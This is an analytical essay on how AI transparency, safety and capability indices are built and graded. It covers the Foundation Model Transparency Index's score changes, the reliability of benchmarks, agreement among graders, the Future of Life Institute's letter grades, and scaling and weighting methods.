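The critics rescored BLOOM-Z at 87, which they later corrected to 85, compared with the official 53. Inapplicable questions explain only part of the gap. If ten of the points that BLOOM-Z missed could never have applied to it, leaving them out would give 53 out of 90, or 59%. Most of the remaining difference depends on what the graders should have accepted as disclosure. The critics point to facts in the project's research paper, data documentation and licence that the graders did not credit.

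The critique is right about the name, but its remedy is less convincing. Lambert and colleagues understand transparency as researchers do, to mean that others can inspect and reproduce the work. By that standard, model weights and data should count for far more than three points. But a journalist or regulator may care less about reproducing the model than about who uses it and what the company paid its data workers, which they cannot learn from the weights or data. Researchers, journalists and regulators can all fairly call what they want transparency, but a single total cannot serve them equally well.

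### What the builders changed

The team replied to the criticism about weights that open developers could earn points on six indicators, including the versioning protocol and the change log. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. Only one of those points therefore required openness, which supports the critics' count.

The team said it would give points on user data to any developer that stated it did not store or sell such data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might ask about. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the rule that disclosure must be explicit, even when a developer considers the answer obvious. The rule makes scoring more consistent, but a developer that publishes an entire dataset may still not receive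 the point for disclosing its size if it doesn't state the figure.

Developers got a better chance to make such statements in 2024, when the team asked them for reports. The team also replaced BLOOM-Z with StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, another open research collaboration, which worked with Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. StarCoder came first with 85 points, including all 32 upstream points. An open research project could therefore do very well on the original questions, at least when someone submitted a report for it.

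Average scores for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers declared that they used no outside labour. Without those three, the average was 36%. The 50% therefore partly measures how many developers had nothing to disclose, although it is fair not to penalise them for that.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made the larger revision in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. As before, they left out nonprofit and academic developers, whose practices differ from those of companies. The first edition had judged one company by a research collaboration's model, BLOOM-Z, but all 13 developers scored in 2025 are companies with flagship models of their own. Lambert was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators.

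The team also made many questions harder. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for saying that a language model was capable of "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the last stages of development. A developer that claims outsiders can reproduce its evaluations must publish the code and prompts. Other questions became narrower, asking for a developer's five largest sources of a given type of data instead of all of them. New indicators cover synthetic data, whistleblower protection and how the developer is organised.

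Releasing the weights still earns one point. A fully open project can earn a few more, because other indicators reward access to the training data, enough detail to replicate the data, and code for training the model. Far more indicators reward written answers about the company and its products.

Developers can now also earn points for some information they don't have. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, which was one of the critics' complaints, but it gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. This is fair to the company, but it changes what the score means. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, has full marks for usage data, although no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM both say that their customers hold this information. Writer's 100% is reasonable if transparency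 means candour, but readers learn very little from it about how people use the models.

### From 37 to 58 to 41

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions and then fell by 17. Both changes partly reflect factors other than how open the industry became.

The average score rose between 2023 and 2024. The indicators stayed the same, but the team changed how it collected information. In 2023 it searched for public documents, while in 2024 it asked developers to report, and they could include facts they had never published. Bommasani and colleagues found that these new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average, which would otherwise have been about 44.

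The team scored three developers on the same model in both editions. OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4, Meta gained six for Llama 2, and AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2. The public did learn more about Jurassic-2. But the score of 25 had looked like evidence of secrecy, and it may have been low largely because nobody had asked AI21 Labs for the information.

In 2025 the indicators, the mix of companies and the way the team collected information all changed. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. It researched six others itself, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports the year before. The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two averages cover different sets of companies, so the nine companies in both editions are a better guide to how scores changed.

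| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

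The average for these nine fell about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The other 11 points of the overall fall came from the change in membership. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, including StarCoder's 85, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Even the six points don't measure how much less the companies disclosed, because a company that published the same kinds of facts in both years could lose points when the questions got harder. The team could have separated the two effects by also scoring the 2025 documents against the old indicators. That comparison would have been imperfect, since nobody had asked the companies the old questions again, but it would have given a much better idea of how much the standard had changed.

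There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. Wan and colleagues list specific facts that companies used to disclose but left out for their new models, and changes in the indicators' wording cannot explain these omissions. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training data size, training compute, energy use and emissions. Meta used to disclose both the type and number of chips it used (16,000), but now gives only the type and the total hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.

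IBM and Writer improved on the same new questions, so the harder standard did not lower every company's score. Amazon and Meta both wrote their own reports in both years, yet Meta lost 27 more points than Amazon. Unless the new questions suited Amazon much better, Meta probably became less open relative to its competitors.

Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. The team scored it on an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and Mistral did not write the second report. Some of the fall reflects a real change in Mistral's flagship model, and some may reflect facts that the team could not find. Anthropic's five-point fall is too small to show a real decline, because the questions and the writer of the report also changed.

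The longer comparison is just as uncertain. The 2025 average is close to that of 2023, which Wan and colleagues describe as a return to the level at which the index began. But the six companies in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, even though the questions were harder. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27. Wan and colleagues' description fits only one of the six, Google, which gained one point.

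The index supports the conclusion that large developers disclosed little in 2025, especially about data and computing power, and that several had withdrawn information they used to publish. But it does not support the claim that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points or any other specific amount.

### Benchmarks as indicators

Capability indices can have these problems too, even though their indicators are test results rather than judgements about documents. Somebody chose the test questions, and those questions may measure less than the benchmark's name suggests.

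In *Measuring What Matters* (November 2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences that presented benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts examined what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored the answers. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so many reported differences could have been due to chance.

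One weakness of some tests is that they measure two skills at once. For example, a logic puzzle may require the answer in an exact format, so a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong appears unable to reason. The score accurately records how many answers matched, but it reflects both reasoning and the ability to follow the format.

The review covers published papers, so it doesn't show that half of the benchmarks in any particular index are badly defined. Index builders can choose better ones, but a paper's acceptance at a good conference doesn't guarantee that its benchmark has passed a serious check of construct validity.

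A 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 81% test only for risks their builders had defined in advance, and 79% report results as pass or fail rates.

Tests for known risks are useful, but a developer learns more from failing one than from passing it. If twenty benchmarks all test whether a model will explain how to make a weapon or repeat a slur, a model can pass every one and still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. Adding a twenty-first benchmark of the same kind makes the average more precise without covering anything new.

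Pass rates also do not measure the severity of failures. If two models each fail one test in 100, one by making a rude remark and the other by giving working instructions for a poison, both score 99%. An index that uses that score as its input cannot recover the difference.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

Index builders sometimes defend weak indicators by saying that the errors will cancel out in the average. This is true of independent errors. If one benchmark happens to be too easy for a model and another too hard, averaging them helps.

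Suppose each benchmark measures a model's ability with an error whose standard deviation is 10 points, and that the errors of any two benchmarks correlate at ρ. The error of an average over k benchmarks then has this variance:

100 × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If ρ is 0, an average over nine benchmarks has a standard error of 3.3 points, and an average over 100 has a standard error of 1. If ρ is 0.3, the standard errors are 6.1 and 5.5. As the number of benchmarks, k, grows, the variance approaches 100ρ, which is 30 here, so the standard error never falls below about 5.5.

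Different benchmarks can share an error for several reasons. A model's training data may include many of the test questions, and the model may have memorized the answers. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened, because none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Many benchmarks also use similar formats, and a developer can train a model to handle the format without improving its other abilities.

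An error that is equal for every model does not change the ranking. If memorised questions add five points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the order stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models gain more than others, which is likely because developers train on different data.

As with the World Bank's sources, agreement between the benchmarks cannot show that they measure what they are meant to measure, because a model that has memorised the answers to nine tests will do well on all nine.

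The transparency index may also have an error that its indicators share. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those the team researched itself averaged 25. The team can miss public information. When it ran an AI agent alongside its own search, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found on eight. The team also can't find facts that a company would have published only in its own report. Both problems affect many indicators at once, so using 100 indicators doesn't average the error out.

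Some of the gap is probably real, since secretive companies may also be less willing to prepare a report. To check this, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something publicly visible, such as open weights or a change log. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, which is proportionally a much smaller gap than the one in total scores. Six fairly easy indicators cannot show exactly how much of the remaining gap comes from the reports, but they help answer that question more than another hundred indicators scored from the same reports would.

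## How graders turn evidence into scores, and how far they agree

Graders read a company's documents and judge them to produce a transparency score of 46 or a safety grade of C+. Their judgments range from small ones, such as whether a sentence in a technical report counts as disclosing energy use, to very large ones, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Another competent grader might decide differently, so careful index builders have two or more people grade the same evidence independently and then calculate how closely they agree.

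### Three statistics for agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each check 100 yes-or-no indicators for a secretive company, and each awards a point on five indicators, but not the same five. Their agreement is 90%, because both gave zero on the other 90 indicators, even though they disagree on every indicator that either of them counted as disclosed.

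Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders awarded their points at random. If one grader awards a share a of the points and the other a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In the example this is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0.6 means that the graders disagreed 60% less often than they would have by scoring at random.

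Kappa suits yes-or-no items. It suits letter grades less well because the basic version treats a B against an F as no worse than a B against a B−. For grades, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, which treats them as numbers and estimates how much of their variation comes from differences between the companies:

ICC = σ²(companies) / [σ²(companies) + σ²(graders) + σ²(residual)]

The variance σ²(graders) measures how much graders differ in overall strictness. The residual variance covers everything else, such as one grader's distrust of a particular company.

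Suppose a strict reviewer gives four companies B, C, D and F, and a lenient one gives them A, B, C and D. On the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0, the grades are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4, 3, 2, 1. The reviewers never give a company the same grade, so their percentage agreement is zero. But the company variance is 1.67, the grader variance is 0.5 and the residual is zero, so the intraclass correlation is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. Someone who only wants the ranking can leave out the grader variance, which raises the correlation to 1, but it should stay in if the question is whether the last company deserves to fail.

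### Double scoring in the transparency index

Every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index reports how often its scorers agree. Two team members independently score each company on each indicator, then discuss any differences and settle on one score. Their initial scores matched 85.2% of the time in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024. Wan and colleagues report that the rate rose to 89.4% in 2025, with 138 disagreements in 1,300 scores.

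For 2023 the team also calculated a kappa of 0.67. Wan and colleagues give no kappa for 2025, but a rough estimate is possible. The companies ended up with about 41% of the points, but the double scoring took place before they replied to their initial scores, and the replies raised the scores by 9.7 points on average. The scorers had therefore awarded only about 31% of the points. If both awarded points at that rate, chance agreement is 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.57 and kappa is about 0.75, which is higher than the 2023 figure. This estimate is not exact, because the two scorers may have awarded points at different rates.

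Some of the improvement probably comes from the new indicators, which specify more precisely what a company must disclose. The team also gave companies, for the first time, an example of a satisfactory answer to each question. Almost every answer from IBM follows the format of these examples. Answers in a standard format are easier to score consistently, but not necessarily more informative.

A single kappa for all 13 companies also hides differences between them. Midjourney and xAI finished with 14 points each. If graders award 14% of the points, chance agreement is 0.76, so an agreement rate of 89% for one of these companies would mean a kappa of only 0.56. Graders can easily agree that a company has disclosed almost nothing, but the few items on which it has disclosed something are harder to score.

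The 138 disagreements average about 11 per company. The final totals are 95, 72, 66, 46, 41, 39, 35, 32, 31, 26, 18, 14 and 14 (Wan and colleagues; Stanford CRFM), and only two of the twelve gaps between neighbouring companies are as large as 11 points.

This comparison makes the ranking look less reliable than it is, because a company's disputed points would rarely all be settled the same way. Suppose the team had settled each dispute by tossing a coin. The standard deviation of a company's total would be √11 / 2, or about 1.7 points, and that of the difference between two companies' totals would be about 2.3. A gap of less than about 4.6 points could then easily be due to chance. Six of the twelve gaps are that small, including Google's lead over Amazon and DeepSeek's lead over Meta.

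The team's discussions surely settled disputes better than coin tosses would have, because many disputes in 2023 arose when one scorer had overlooked a document. But a scorer who finds one company's report unusually clear may repeatedly give that company the benefit of the doubt, whereas coin tosses are independent of one another.

The broad groups are more reliable than the exact ranks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own announcement of the results, describes three clusters that score around 75, 35 and 15. Disagreement between the scorers is too small to close the gaps between these clusters.

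### Letter grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute leaves far more to its graders. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it in six grading sheets, one per domain. The sheets define 37 indicators, explain why each matters and describe what the nine companies have done about it. They also summarise relevant laws in China, the European Union and three American states.

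Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Most are academics who work on machine learning or AI governance, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. One, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest.

The calculation has four steps.

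1. Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains assigned to them. Not every reviewer grades every domain.
2. The reviewer gives each company one letter grade for the domain, judged against an absolute standard and not against the other companies.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0, a B− is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3) and averages them over the reviewers.
4. It averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

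The reviewers use the 37 indicators as reading material and do not score them one by one. The indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer may base most of a grade on one and ignore another.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
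| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

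None of the nine companies scored well. Grades were lowest in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Six companies failed that category.

The letter grades are less precise than the numerical scores. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B−, but its overall grade is a C+, so the institute apparently rounds down. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+. Its grade is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text, and a C would be a drop from the previous edition.

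The rounding also prevents readers from recovering the scores from the letters. Averaging the published domain letters gives Alibaba Cloud 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57, but in the official scores Z.ai is ahead by 0.01.

### Why the institute relies on judgement

The institute does not set weights within domains, so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. The summaries of laws and regulations also leave room for judgement, giving reviewers a point of reference without setting thresholds for particular grades.

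There is a good case for having reviewers use judgement rather than a checklist. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and had suppressed dissent in other cases. A checklist that gave a point for having a policy would have missed this. Reviewers made a similar judgement about safety frameworks, in which companies say which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The institute reports that four leading companies weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Some of their frameworks had grown longer, and a simple count of contents might have recorded that as progress.

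The drawback is that two reviewers can read the same sheet and grade different things. One member of the panel argued that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A reviewer with that view will probably give a company less credit for publishing such research than a reviewer who considers it the most promising approach. If their grades differ, it is because they have different ideas of what makes a company safe, not because either has misread the evidence. The average of their grades does not correspond to either idea.

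Scoring Chinese companies raises a similar problem. According to the grading sheets, American companies often make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies face many draft laws and official standards, and it is not obvious which predicts behaviour better. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. A reviewer judging how safe the products are should give credit for obeying a strict law, but one judging how much the company cares about safety might give none.

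The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that discretion conflicts with consistency. It publishes nothing that would show how serious the conflict is.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate the panel's reliability

An intraclass correlation requires the individual grades, which the Future of Life Institute keeps confidential. The averages cannot replace them, because a domain score of 2.0 could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, three an F and one a C. The average would be almost meaningless in the second case, but readers could not tell the two cases apart from the published score.

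The panel's average may well be reliable even if its members are not. If a single reviewer's grades have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of:

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, an average over seven reviewers has a reliability of 0.88 and an average over three has 0.75. The difference matters because reviewers grade only some of the domains, and the institute does not say how many reviewers graded each one.

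Partial grading can also skew comparisons between domains. If the strictest reviewers happened to grade existential safety, every company's grade there would be too low. The ranking within the domain would not change, but the finding that it is the industry's weakest domain could partly reflect who graded it. I doubt this explains much of the gap, given six failing grades, but only the reviewers' individual grades could rule it out.

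Comparisons over time have the same weakness. One reviewer joined the panel for this edition, and the Current Harms domain gained two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Four companies' overall grades fell and one rose. Some of those changes may reflect the new reviewer or the new evidence.

The institute would help readers most by publishing a table of every grade by company, domain and reviewer, with code letters in place of names. Readers could then tell whether grades differ because some reviewers are stricter overall or because reviewers disagree about particular companies. But reviewers may be more candid when their grades are confidential, and with only seven named reviewers, people might guess who had failed which company. If that is a concern, the institute could instead publish the number of reviewers, the spread of their grades for each company and domain, and an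 intraclass correlation for each domain. It could do this without releasing individual grades, though it might have to merge some figures where only two or three people graded a domain.

Even a high intraclass correlation would not justify every rank. The companies' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66, and with differences that large the statistic can be high even if reviewers cannot distinguish companies with adjacent ranks. Z.ai, for example, leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If four people graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from D to D+, its overall score across the six domains would rise by 0.3 / (4 × 6) = 0.0125, which could be enough to put it ahead.

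### Credit for cooperating with the index

Two unusual indicators among the ten under information sharing record whether a company completed the Future of Life Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

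The survey indicator is partly defensible because the institute publishes the answers, which makes companies that respond more transparent. The survey's 35 questions cover matters that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. But the answers also serve as evidence in other domains. A company that reveals a whistleblowing policy in the survey helps its governance grade and can then get credit again for having answered. A company that had already published the same facts on its website but skipped the survey would miss the second credit.

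The five companies that responded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest overall scores. This does not show that answering raised their grades. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and the answers may have shown reviewers good practices they would otherwise have missed. For the leading four, the gaps are too large for one indicator to matter much, but a difference of about 0.06 in the information-sharing average would account for all of fifth-placed Z.ai's lead over Alibaba.

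The endorsement indicator is harder to justify, because a company discloses nothing about its products or practices by endorsing a ban. A company could be open, test its models carefully and still oppose a ban because it thinks the policy would fail, while another could endorse the ban and change nothing. A company's public position is somewhat relevant, since the domain's full title includes "public messaging" and what leaders say about extreme risks may be evidence of how they will behave. But if the index is meant to measure safety practices, support for one contested policy should not count, particularly when the organisation doing the grading is campaigning for it.

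Reviewers choose their own weights, so they may have ignored both indicators. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, which is another drawback of letting them choose.

### What graders do when there is no evidence

Graders often have to score companies that have published nothing on a subject. A transparency index measures disclosure, so it rightly gives these companies a zero. For a safety index, the lack of published evidence might mean that a company does nothing or that it does something privately.

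The Future of Life Institute says poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice. For example, it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose their security spending. It also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

Its reviewers did not all treat missing evidence in the same way. On governance, some found little to evaluate for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported at these companies. Both observations are accurate, but a lack of reported cases could mean that employees are content, that they have no safe way to complain, or that journalists pay less attention to the company. All three companies received an F, so the difference in approach probably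 did not help any of them, but the institute could easily have given the panel a common rule for missing evidence.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes explicit rules for turning evidence into scores for its AI Pluralism Index, which is meant to measure how far the people affected by AI can influence its goals, data, safeguards and use. Graders look for public documents on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. They use what they find to score each indicator from 0 to 1, or mark it as unknown.

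The index then has three scores. The evidence score counts every unknown as 0, the known-only score averages only the indicators with evidence, and the optimistic score counts every unknown as 1. A separate figure, coverage, is the share of indicators with evidence.

Suppose there are ten indicators. A secretive company has evidence on four and earns three points. A more open company has evidence on nine and earns six.

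| Company | Coverage | Evidence score | Known-only score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive | 40% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Open | 90% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The open company's evidence score is twice the secretive company's, but the secretive company is ahead on the other two scores. The known-only score would be fair if the unknown indicators were similar to the known ones, but companies choose what to publish, so the secretive company has probably published its best results. If the open company withdrew the documents that reveal its three failures, its known-only score would rise from 0.67 to 1.00 with no change in how it treats people.

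Counting unknowns as zero removes that reward for hiding failures, but it does not reward disclosing them, since an admitted failure and a hidden one both score zero. It is also unfair to a company that does good work but publishes little about it. A buyer who needs proof before signing a contract may reasonably accept that unfairness, and Mushkani recommends the evidence score for purchasing and safety-critical uses. For research, Mushkani recommends the known-only score together with the range from the evidence score to the optimistic score.

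The ranges in the pilot are very wide because there is so little evidence. OpenAI has the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40%. If coverage is the same in all four parts of the index, its evidence score is about 0.32 × 0.40 = 0.13 and its optimistic score is about 0.73. Anthropic, in second place with a known-only score of 0.20 and coverage of about 28%, would range from about 0.06 to 0.78. OpenAI's whole range lies inside Anthropic's, so the pilot gives very little basis for judging which company is more pluralistic. Half the organisations in the pilot have coverage of around 18% or less, so their ranges would be even wider.

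The three scores also depend on whether graders record missing evidence as zero or as unknown, and graders may differ on this. For yes-or-no items, an unknown counts as missing. For items with partial credit, the scoring guide assigns 0 when there is "no verifiable artifact", which seems much like an unknown. Entering a zero lowers the known-only score, while entering "unknown" leaves it unchanged. Having two graders score the same items would show how often they disagree. Mushkani promises agreement statistics with each release but gives none with the pilot results.

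### Agreement among graders who share their evidence

Graders who read the same incomplete file can agree completely and still be wrong, like the World Bank's sources if they share a bias.

The transparency index gives some evidence of how large such errors can be. The two scorers for each company disagreed on about 11 indicators. After seeing the initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points as a result. Wan and colleagues do not say how many of these changes concerned indicators on which the scorers had agreed, but many must have, since there were nearly twice as many changes as disagreements. Many of the original zeros were correct when given, because the company had not yet disclosed the information. Others were presumably mistakes that both scorers made, and the two kinds cannot be told apart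 from the 89.4% agreement rate.

The scorers also belonged to the team that wrote the indicators. That helps them apply the rules consistently, but they share any misunderstanding built into the rules. After the 2024 edition, the team raised the possibility of using outside scorers, but team members did the scoring again in 2025.

The safety panel is more independent of the builders, since its members work elsewhere and write their own justifications. But all seven reviewers start from the institute's grading sheets, so they may all make the same error if the staff miss a relevant document or a company's report is false. The same problem can arise when developers use several AI models to grade a chatbot's answers, because the models may have learned from similar data.

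The panel may also share assumptions. The institute chose experts in alignment and control or in governance, and one of them, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. They are sensible people to ask about existential safety, but a panel of hospital safety inspectors or consumer lawyers might agree with one another just as closely and give quite different grades, perhaps because they put more weight on harms to current users.

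A stronger check would be to have two teams collect the evidence separately and two panels with different backgrounds grade both files. If the panels disagreed over the same file, the institute would know the grades depended on who was judging. If one panel graded the two files differently, the difference would come from how the evidence was collected. Close agreement across both files and both panels would support the grades much better than agreement within one panel, although both teams would still rely largely on what the companies had chosen to disclose.

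## Common scales and weights

After graders score the indicators, the index's builders have to put the scores on a common scale and decide how much each indicator counts. Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the weights, although handbooks treat scaling and weighting as separate steps.

### Min-max scaling, standard scores and ranks

Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1, and places the others in proportion between them:

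scaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A standard score, or z-score, is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Ranking keeps only the order of the companies and discards the distances between them.

The three invented companies show how much the choice can matter. Their scores already run from 0 to 100, so the builders could average them as they are, which puts company C first, or rescale each domain before averaging. All the averages in the table use equal weights. For the ranks, first place in a domain earns three points, second place two and third place one.

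| Company | Original scores | Min-max | Standard scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 2.33 |
| B | 60.0 | 0.39 | −0.32 | 1.67 |
| C | 61.7 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 2.00 |

All three kinds of rescaling put A first and C second. With min-max scaling, this is mainly because of governance. Governance scores range from 60 to 80, and disclosure scores from 10 to 75. Min-max scaling gives both ranges the same length, so a point of governance counts 65 / 20 = 3.25 times as much as a point of disclosure. The builders would get the same ranking if they kept the original scores and weighted testing at 23%, governance at 59% and disclosure at 18%.

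Stretching the governance scores makes sense if they are bunched together only because graders avoid the ends of the scale. But if 0 and 100 stand for the worst and best governance a company could have, the three companies are fairly similar, and stretching exaggerates the differences.

Min-max scaling also makes each company's score depend on the others. If a fourth company joins with 50 for testing, 0 for governance and 50 for disclosure, it comes last but widens the range of governance scores from 20 points to 80. B's average rises to 0.640 and C's to 0.625, so B overtakes C although neither company's raw scores have changed. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre warn that outliers can become unintended benchmarks in this way. The Environmental Sustainability Index, which covers countries, limits the problem by resetting values beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to those percentiles.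 This does little for an index of nine companies, where a single outlier is 11% of the sample.

Ranks are immune to outliers, but they discard the distances between scores. Company A comes last for disclosure with 10 points and would still come last with 59. Standard scores keep the distances but are awkward to compare over time, because the mean and standard deviation change from year to year. Builders can avoid this by using the mean and standard deviation from a base year, or by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, as the World Bank now does for its scores from 0 to 100.

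Another common method divides every value by the leader's value. The handbook gives an example with two countries and an index of temperature and humidity. From one year to the next, the first country's score rises slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit. The direction of the change should not depend on the unit. Dividing by the leader's value only makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as length or money. Min-max scaling and standard scores give the same result in either unit.

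Letter grades also have to be put on a numerical scale. On the American scale that the Future of Life Institute uses, an F is worth 0 and a D− is worth 0.7, while other neighbouring grades differ by only 0.3 or 0.4. Moving up from an F to a D− therefore raises a company's score by about twice as much as any other single step.

Capability indices usually average percentages of correct answers. These percentages share a scale, but their spread can differ widely between benchmarks. Suppose the leading models score between 95% and 97% on one benchmark and between 20% and 70% on another. In a plain average, the easy benchmark has almost no effect on the ranking. Min-max scaling would give the two benchmarks the same range, but then a few badly written questions on the easy one could decide which model comes first.

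### Ways of setting weights

*Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005), a forerunner of the OECD handbook, covers nine ways of setting weights. Most index builders instead weight everything equally.

Equal weighting assumes that every indicator is worth the same. According to the OECD and the Joint Research Centre, it may also hide that the builders had no basis for choosing weights. The resulting weights depend heavily on how the builders divided up the subject, since splitting one indicator into two doubles its weight. Builders sometimes check correlations to look for such double counting, but correlations alone can't show whether two indicators measure the same thing. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. These could be two measures of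 one thing, or two separate steps that firms tend to take together.

In budget allocation, experts divide a fixed number of points, often 100, among the indicators. This assumes that the experts can compare all the indicators and mean the same thing by "important". The handbook recommends the method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people find longer lists too hard to judge. Experts could therefore use it to weight the six domains of the AI Safety Index, but not its 37 indicators.

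Suppose experts give testing 50 points, governance 30 and disclosure 20. The original scores of the three invented companies then produce these totals:

- A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 71
- B: 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 60
- C: 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 75 = 56

Company C, which came first with equal weights, is now last, and A leads by 11 points.

Principal components analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most between units when the squared weights must add up to 1. Indicators that move together get large weights, and an indicator that doesn't correlate with the others gets a very small one. This method suits a reflective model but is hard to defend in a formative one, whose indicators need not correlate.

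Weights from principal component analysis can penalize something the index is meant to reward. In the toy table, companies that test more disclose less, so the first principal component gives testing a weight of 0.59, governance 0.52 and disclosure −0.62. A company would therefore lose points by disclosing more. A larger sample with the same pattern would also give disclosure a negative weight.

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each unit, such as a company or country, the weights that maximize its score, on the condition that no unit would score above 1 with those weights. The method assumes that a unit is good at the things it considers important. That may be fair to governments, since one country can reasonably care more about health and another about schooling.

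In the toy table, all three companies get a perfect score. A puts all its weight on testing, and C puts all its weight on disclosure. B weights the two equally, which gives it 60 points to C's 57.5 and A's 50. Any company that leads on a single indicator can get a perfect score by putting all its weight there, so the method is nearly useless for comparing nine companies on 37 indicators. It is also a poor fit for safety, because a company that tests its models badly should not be able to give testing no weight.

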